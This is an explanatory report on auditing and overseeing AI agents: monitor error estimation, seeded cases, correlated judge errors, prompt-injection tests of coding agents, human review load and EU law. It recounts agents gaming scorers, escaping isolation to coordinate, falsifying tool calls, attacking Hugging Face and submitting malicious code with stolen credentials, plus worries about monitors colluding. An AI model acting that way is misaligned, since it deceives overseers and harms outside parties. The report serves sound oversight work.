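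The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 1.5% to 3.4% in this example, so the true number could be from about 150 to 340. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, even though it was estimated from ten times as many labelled cases as the catch rate. Almost all the sessions are acceptable, so a small error in the false-alarm rate corresponds to many alarms. If that rate were really 2%, the estimate would fall by half, to 1.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, for example ten cases of each kind, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

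The correction works poorly when an auditor can barely tell bad sessions from acceptable ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. If the gap shrinks from 79 percentage points to 20, the interval becomes about four times as wide. The formula gives zero or less for an auditor that raises no alarms, so it would have estimated zero defects in the 100 coffee conversations, where a person had found 23.

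The formula also assumes that the auditor's error rates on the labelled cases hold in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues show that the mix of good and bad cases can change without biasing the result, as long as those error rates stay the same. But constructed bad cases are often easier to spot than real ones. If the auditor catches 80% of constructed bad cases but only 50% of real ones, the true base rate in the example is 4.1% instead of 2.5%.

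Cases that resemble each other add further uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had judged whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because pairs from the same paper may have a lot in common. An organisation should likewise resample whole sessions or users instead of single actions.

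### Planting known bad cases

When bad sessions are rare, a random sample may contain too few to measure a catch rate. A tester can instead place known bad cases, called seeded cases, among ordinary ones. For example, the tester could copy the record of a harmless upload session and change the destination to a public site. Nobody has to run the command, because the auditor only reads the record. Even one seeded case with a faulty cart would have shown that the coffee company's check could not mark it as a failure.

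A high catch rate on seeded cases can be meaningless. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses 400 trajectories from a simulated support desk, some correct and some with a fault inserted at one step. A fairly small model received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the model could not have detected the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, because it flagged the correct runs just as often.

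To expose this, Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the original, correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference was zero in those four cases. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the difference was 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged. When it was told to check each step, it flagged every faulty copy and none of the originals, a difference of 1.00. A tester should therefore keep the original of each seeded case and run the auditor on both versions.

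The edit may also leave a trace that reveals which cases were altered. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found, for example, that in one agent's trajectories in Who&When Pro, the recorded reasoning stopped where researchers had inserted the error. A tester can control for this by also making harmless edits, such as replacing one permitted destination with another, and checking that the auditor passes them.

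Seeded cases test the auditor only on the kinds of fault that testers think of. Past incidents are a good source of cases because they show what the organisation's agents actually do. It is best to hide some cases from the people who tune the auditor, because they may otherwise fit it to those cases. If the cases go through the ordinary alarm system, the test also measures how long the response takes.

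### Checking the state of the systems

For the upload session, a short program could check whether today's report is on the internal drive and whether a copy is on the public site, without using the agent's log or anyone's opinion of it. If the program finds a public copy after the auditor passed the session, the auditor has missed a case. An organisation can run a check like this on every session, so it finds misses that a random sample would probably not include.

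State checks are especially useful for faults that a reader can spot only by comparing several steps. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, the auditor has to compare the allergy with the items in the cart. Zhang and colleagues found that their auditor was worst at faults that depended on earlier turns. They suggest showing it the cart before and after each change, but they have not tested this.

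A state check finds only what somebody thought to look for. A program that searches one public site won't find a report posted on another, and it won't detect that an agent read a password and sent it elsewhere. People still need to review samples by hand to find faults that nobody anticipated.

### Auditors that make the same mistakes

Dubois and colleagues also suggest using a text search or a set of fixed rules as the second auditor, and comparing its results with the model's verdicts. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because both may be wrong for the same reason.

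*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers.

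In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct against 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

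The danger in reviewing agents is that the auditor will share the misunderstanding that led the agent to act. If both take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history, the agent will overwrite it and the auditor will approve.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answers came from a majority of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation *r* between their errors, their votes are worth about

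*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

It is less clear how much using a model from a different developer helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that votes from ten models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Models from the same family shared more errors than models from different families on one collection of questions, but fewer on another. All these studies tested models on questions or pairs of answers instead of agents' records, so the correlations between models' errors may differ when they review agents.

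Choosing an auditor from another developer is still a sensible precaution, but the organisation should test whether it helps. It can run both auditors on the same known bad cases and count how many of the first auditor's misses the second catches. If it catches very few, the money would be better spent on state checks or human labels.

OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents raises a more serious version of this problem. In a public discussion of the monitor, one critic objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, so if the model began to scheme, it could choose not to report what it saw. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor shared this concern and agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but said that in practice several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory. He still thought it made sense to rely mainly on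 the most capable models, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI had found came from agents trying too hard to complete their task.

The older models make the arrangement safer, since conduct would go undetected only if every monitor missed or concealed it. But all the monitors come from the same developer and may share training methods and some blind spots. OpenAI could answer the objection more fully by publishing how often each monitor catches seeded cases that the others miss.

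### Two outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned two outside companies to test Claude Code's auto mode. In the first test, a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another set hidden. After Anthropic improved the gate, Apollo retested it on the hidden set.

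On the hidden set, the gate now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Suppose it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. It would now catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, for 78 misses in total. Comparing versions case by case is worthwhile because the overall miss rate would not reveal the 18 new failures.

The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined, including the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the gate. Anthropic does not give separate miss rates for the hidden set. The improvement on hidden attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than fit the gate to known examples. But Anthropic does not report whether the false-alarm rate changed, and a gate can also catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

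The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using versions of Claude Code and Codex from July 2026. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios.

| Product and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode, three Claude models | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass mode, average of the latest Claude models | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
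| Codex, Full Access, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Anthropic describes the auto-mode result as none of 720 attempts. How much that proves depends on how alike the ten repeats of each scenario are. If they were unrelated, there would be 720 separate attempts, and the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. If every repeat always gave the same result, there would really be only 72 attempts, and the bound would be about 4%. Kohli's formula also works for repeats, with ten attempts per scenario in place of the nine models:

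| Correlation between repeats | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation from a test with no successes. The bound also applies only to attacks like these, which the attackers had optimised against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attack designed against auto mode itself might do better.

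The result is also very weak evidence about the gate. Without a gate, the Claude models let through only 0.09% of the attacks. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so about half of all tests of that size would record no successes even if the gate did nothing. Most of the protection in this test came from the models, which did not follow the planted instructions.

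For Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% in Full Access to 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. This is better evidence that the added protection works, but Full Access also switches off the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software and did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the 5.83% rate may no longer apply.

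### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to rely on an automated auditor whose findings people could only partly check. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

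Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. The investigators accepted no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use and could remove non-public information from the report.

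The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of that length. They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The automated search for these calls missed several cases, so the true share was probably higher. All the cases found were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. According to METR, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no reasoning about deceiving people.

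GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice of auditor because it had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators "cannot rule out" that it lied or was deliberately misleading in some of its analysis. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

The investigators did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the first analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem,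 partly because the other agents had approved the change. Anyone who treated this second review as an independent check would have ended up with a less accurate account.

The investigators' best safeguard was a second source of evidence, a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not have made this estimate from the transcripts alone. The transcripts also did not record the times of individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

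METR reports that access to more data also led to significant revisions in the findings. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. Records selected for known signs of misconduct tend to leave out kinds of misconduct that nobody knew to search for.

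An organisation can prepare for such a case by keeping its main log where agents can't change it and recording network traffic separately. It can also ask the other party. Hugging Face reported when it had cut off the agents' access, and its account matched the transcripts. For each important finding from an automated auditor, a person should read the original passage and look for the same event in a record that the agent did not produce.

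## Dividing the work between people and models

A model can check thousands of actions a day, while a person can properly examine perhaps a few dozen. An organisation that uses both has to decide which actions each reviews and which a fixed rule can settle in advance.

### Sorting the agent's actions

1. List everything the agent can do that has an effect outside its own workspace. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an exhaustive inventory of these external actions is the most basic compliance task for a company that provides agents in the EU. The list should cover effects as well as tools, because a single tool such as a command line can delete files, publish them and change who has access.
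2. Sort the actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much harm they could do. Partnership on AI counts it as high stakes when an agent can handle sensitive personal data, create legal liability through a message or alter critical code. It also treats actions through another company's service as only conditionally reversible, so it is worth trying to undo one before relying on it.
3. Block whatever should never happen with a fixed rule, preferably one that the sandbox or the agent's access rights enforce. Nobody then has to recognise the action as dangerous.
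4. Let low-harm, reversible actions run, and have a session monitor read them later. Send frequent actions whose danger depends on context to a pre-action gate.
5. Reserve people for the few remaining actions, where a mistake would be serious and the right answer depends on something the model can't know.
6. Estimate how many cases a day step 5 will produce, and compare that with the reviewers' time. If there are too many, go back to step 3.

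For the agent in the upload session, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the upload script | Yes, from version control | Low | Nobody in advance; a monitor reads the session |
| Upload the report to the internal drive | Yes | Low | A fixed rule allows it |
| Run a script from another team | Partly | Medium | The gate |
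| Delete old reports from the drive | Only from a backup | Medium | The gate if there is a recent backup, otherwise a person |
| Give a supplier access to the drive | The access, but not copies already made | High | A person |
| Post a report on a public site | No | High | A fixed rule blocks it |

People may classify the same actions differently. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers and label 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87, and agreement among all three was only 0.52, measured by kappa. Simulated reviewers are a poor substitute for people, but the disagreement was mainly about how much risk to accept. More careful labelling won't resolve that disagreement, so somebody with authority has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

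Each escalation also needs an owner and a default outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a flag can otherwise go unread, move between teams or leave the agent suspended indefinitely. If nobody answers, the safer default for serious actions is to refuse the action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown that lets the user cancel before the action goes ahead.

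### How many cases people can take

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for review to be more than nominal:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time that one case needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. Suppose two reviewers each have four hours a day for this work, and a case takes 12 minutes, slightly more than people needed to find and fix a silent defect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The reviewers have 480 minutes, enough for 40 cases. If a monitor sends them 200, they would need 2,400 minutes, five times what they have.

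The average load should stay below 40 cases a day, because some days are busier than others. If cases arrive independently at an average of 40 a day, more than 40 will arrive on about 46% of days. At an average of 32, that happens on about 7% of days, and the team can clear the backlog the next day.

A limit of 32 alarms a day also limits how many false alarms the team can review. If agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them bad, and the monitor catches eight of those, the team has room to review 24 false alarms. The false-alarm rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.24%, which is below the 0.4% Anthropic measured for its gate.

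In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also describe a test of whether the assumed time per case is enough. Someone judges a set of past cases with ample time, then puts the same cases in the ordinary queue and compares the answers. If reviewers find nine of ten faults with ample time but only six in the queue, the organisation has set the load too high or the time per case too low.

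Turan used a simulation to show that sending people more cases can let more dangerous actions through. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated every case, 39% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, the guard escalated 72% of cases, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through.

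Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way. The 72% also doesn't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous. If only one action in a thousand were dangerous, the best share to escalate would be far smaller.

### Forty reviews and 200 alarms

Suppose the monitor raises 200 alarms a day, 20 of them for real problems, and the team can examine 40. Assume for simplicity that a person who examines a case properly always recognises a problem. The team could raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only the 40 most suspicious cases, pick 40 alarms at random, or have a second model read all 200 and choose 40.

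| Approach | Assumption | Real problems found | Misses added each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | None | 4 | 16 |
| Higher threshold | The 40 highest scores include 12 of the 20 problems | 12 | 8 |
| Second model, good | It passes on 90% of real problems and 12% of false alarms | 18 | 2 |
| Second model, mediocre | It passes on 70% of real problems and 14% of false alarms | 14 | 6 |

These misses come on top of the problems that the monitor never flagged. The team could instead rush through all 200 at 2.4 minutes each. At that speed, it would have to recognise at least 60% of the problems to do as well as it would with the higher threshold, and at least 90% to do as well as it would with the good second model.

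A higher threshold takes no work to set up, but how well it works depends on how well the monitor's scores rank the cases. A monitor can be accurate overall and still rank them badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A higher threshold also always excludes the same kinds of case from human review, such as deletions of a single file if the monitor gives those low scores.

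Random sampling finds the fewest problems but gives the team the most information about the full set of alarms. If reviewers find four problems among 40 randomly chosen alarms, the team can estimate that there are about 20 among all 200 and that it is missing about 16. With a raised threshold, the team would know only about the 12 problems it found.

The second model does best in this example if its error rates hold for cases that already look suspicious, which are harder than average. It would cost about $63 a day at the token prices assumed earlier, with 100,000 tokens read per session. People would need 32 more hours to examine the other 160 cases.

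The second model should probably not see the first one's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a model's judgement even when the model can inspect the evidence. But suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. A team can run the second model on cases with known answers, with and without the first verdict, and count how many judgements improve and how many get worse.

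The team could use 36 of its 40 daily reviews for cases the second model passes on and four for a random sample of those it dismissed. In the example, the team would then find about two fewer real problems a day, but after about three months it would have checked 240 dismissed cases. It would expect to find around three real problems among them if the second model is good and nine if it is mediocre, which is enough to tell the two apart with some confidence.

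Before choosing any of these options, the team should sort a week's alarms by cause. If 100 of the 180 daily false alarms come from one internal server that nobody listed as trusted, one new rule for that server removes them without causing more misses elsewhere.

### Why escalation can lower the catch rate

An escalated action still runs if the person approves it. When a model can only refer bad actions to a person, the combined catch rate is

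combined catch rate = *e* × *r*

where *e* is the share of bad actions that the model escalates and *r* is the share of those that the person refuses. The result can never be higher than either rate. In Yan's study, where the model escalated every overreach action, the two together stopped only 53.9%.

The table uses that figure along with the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers and of the people who used the consent ledger.

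| Person refuses | Model escalates 80% | Model escalates 90% | Model escalates 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| 53.9% (Yan, model first) | 43.1% | 48.5% | 53.4% |
| 75.8% (consent ledger) | 60.6% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

A better model helps little if people approve most of what it sends them. In the middle row, improving the model from 90% to 99% raises the combined rate by about five percentage points. If people refused bad actions as often as they did with the ledger, the combined rate would rise by about 20 points with the model still at 90%.

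Escalating flagged actions to a person always stops at least as many bad actions as letting every action run. It stops fewer than having the model block everything it flags, but it lets some acceptable actions go ahead. Suppose a model flags 100 actions, 20 of them bad. Blocking them all stops the 20 bad actions but also 80 acceptable ones. If a person reviews them instead, refusing 54% of the bad actions and approving 90% of the acceptable ones, 72 acceptable actions go ahead, along with about nine bad ones.

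Escalation is then the better choice only if a bad action does less than about eight times as much harm as a wrong block, before counting the reviewer's time. Booking a ride to the airport meets that condition, since a wrong block could mean a missed flight and a wrong approval costs the fare. Publishing a confidential report doesn't, and for actions like that it is safer to block the agent and let the engineer publish the report personally if they want to.

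Research on people working with AI also suggests that the better judge should make the final decision. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but they did better than either alone when people were better than the AI. An organisation can choose who decides separately for each kind of action. A gate may be better at recognising a command that leaks a password, while the user is better placed to say which branches are old.

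### What a model's verdict does to the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias causes two kinds of error: people follow wrong advice, and they miss problems the system did not flag.

A wrong AI suggestion can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 sets of mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

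The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Agreeing and disagreeing should therefore take the same effort on a review screen. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation, the screen discourages people from disagreeing.

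Telling people that a model makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with people who knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

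Reviewers who know the work may defer less to a model. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the three that tested experts on realistic tasks. An engineer who reviews agents in a system they maintain is more like those experts than the online workers, although the radiologists were experts too.

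Some deference to the model would be welcome in escalated cases, because a reviewer who follows its verdict that an action looks bad will refuse more often. But if nine of ten alarms are false, as in the example above, reviewers will soon notice and may stop taking the alarms seriously. Reviewers may instead trust the model too much when it judges a session acceptable, because that verdict gives them less reason to look for a fault.

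An organisation can show the reviewer the verdict, show only the evidence, or ask for the reviewer's own judgement first.

| What the reviewer gets | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, with or without reasons | Quick, and useful when the model is right | People may adopt a wrong verdict; reasons can make this more likely |
| Evidence only: the request, the action and the relevant log lines | The reviewer has to compare the action with the request | If the model chose the lines, they leave out whatever it overlooked |
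| Evidence first, then the verdict once the reviewer has answered | Reduces over-reliance and records an independent judgement | Takes longer, and somebody has to settle disagreements |

None of these studies tested all three on agents' actions, so the choice depends on evidence from other fields. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but increased it in other studies. A log line containing a public address is easier to check than a paragraph on why the agent probably had permission, which a reviewer may accept because it reads well.

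For serious cases, asking for the reviewer's judgement first seems worth the time. If it adds a minute to each 12-minute case, the team in the example can examine about 37 cases a day instead of 40. For quick approvals during a session, showing only the evidence is more practical. Either way, reviewers can still guess the verdict because the case reached them. Adding a few unflagged cases to the queue makes that guess less reliable.

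Having reviewers answer before they see the model's verdict also makes automation bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes measuring it as the rate at which a wrong suggestion overturns a correct first judgement. Suppose reviewers answer 100 cases, then see the verdicts and change 12 wrong answers to right ones and five right answers to wrong ones. The verdicts helped overall, but the organisation should read the five cases to see whether they share a cause. If those were the only cases where the reviewers had been right and the model wrong, the reviewers added no correct answers beyond the model's.

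### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, says that oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

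- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article does not require a person to approve each action. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

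The text therefore seems to allow gates, monitors and sampling for most agent actions, as long as people can step in effectively. Stepping in effectively may still require checking some actions in advance, because nobody can reverse a sent message and a stop button is of little use for an action that takes a second. It would also be hard to call oversight effective if a reviewer had 200 cases and time for only 40.

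The article requires only that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, and Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that awareness isn't enough. An organisation that wants to reduce the bias as well as comply has to change what reviewers see and how much time they have. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

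These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both dates are fixed, so late technical standards should not delay them further. The rules cover a system already on the market before its date only if its design later changes significantly. Separate provisions apply to systems meant for public authorities.

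Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. An agent meant to screen job applicants would normally be high-risk, while a coding agent that repairs upload scripts normally would not. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding human oversight, because oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. Approving each action may also be the easier part of compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements, no matter how many people monitor it.

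### Reasons for human review besides accuracy

An organisation might want a person to make some decisions even if a model caught more bad actions than people do. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it accountable. If an agent rejects a job applicant or deletes a customer's records, the person affected can reasonably expect somebody to explain the decision and put it right.

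Some decisions also belong to a particular person, whatever a model predicts. In Yan's study, some people wanted the $25 lounge pass and others refused it, and no reviewer could have known the right answer without asking them. A model might learn to guess a user's preferences, but it would still need the user's consent. Similarly, an engineer has to decide personally whether to sign off on a change in a medical device's software.

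The usual reply is that a reviewer who has a few seconds for each case and can't see what a command will do approves it in name only, without making a real choice or taking real responsibility. *Flow-by-Flow* describes how this can persist, because the work grows faster than the reviewers' time while people remain responsible for errors. The reviewer then takes the blame for decisions that nobody had time to make, and the organisation can point to the reviewer's approval instead of fixing the process.

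This reply is convincing against routine approval prompts, but it doesn't show that people should have no part in the decision. They can be responsible for fewer decisions instead. An administrator who has had a week to consider a rule that lets an agent delete files older than a year can be responsible for that rule, even though nobody approves each deletion. A reviewer can be responsible for 40 cases a day if they have the time and evidence to judge them.

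The right to refuse also depends on practical conditions. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers need authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back its work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. If a manager counts completed approvals, reviewers are formally allowed to refuse, but each refusal counts against them. One sign of trouble is a reviewer who never refuses, even when the organisation plants an action that any careful person would stop.

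Reid and colleagues also advise setting aside a share of decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep the skills to oversee the rest. These can include cases that a model would handle well. Because the cases partly serve as practice, an organisation shouldn't judge their value only by how many errors people catch. It should choose cases where a human mistake is easy to correct.
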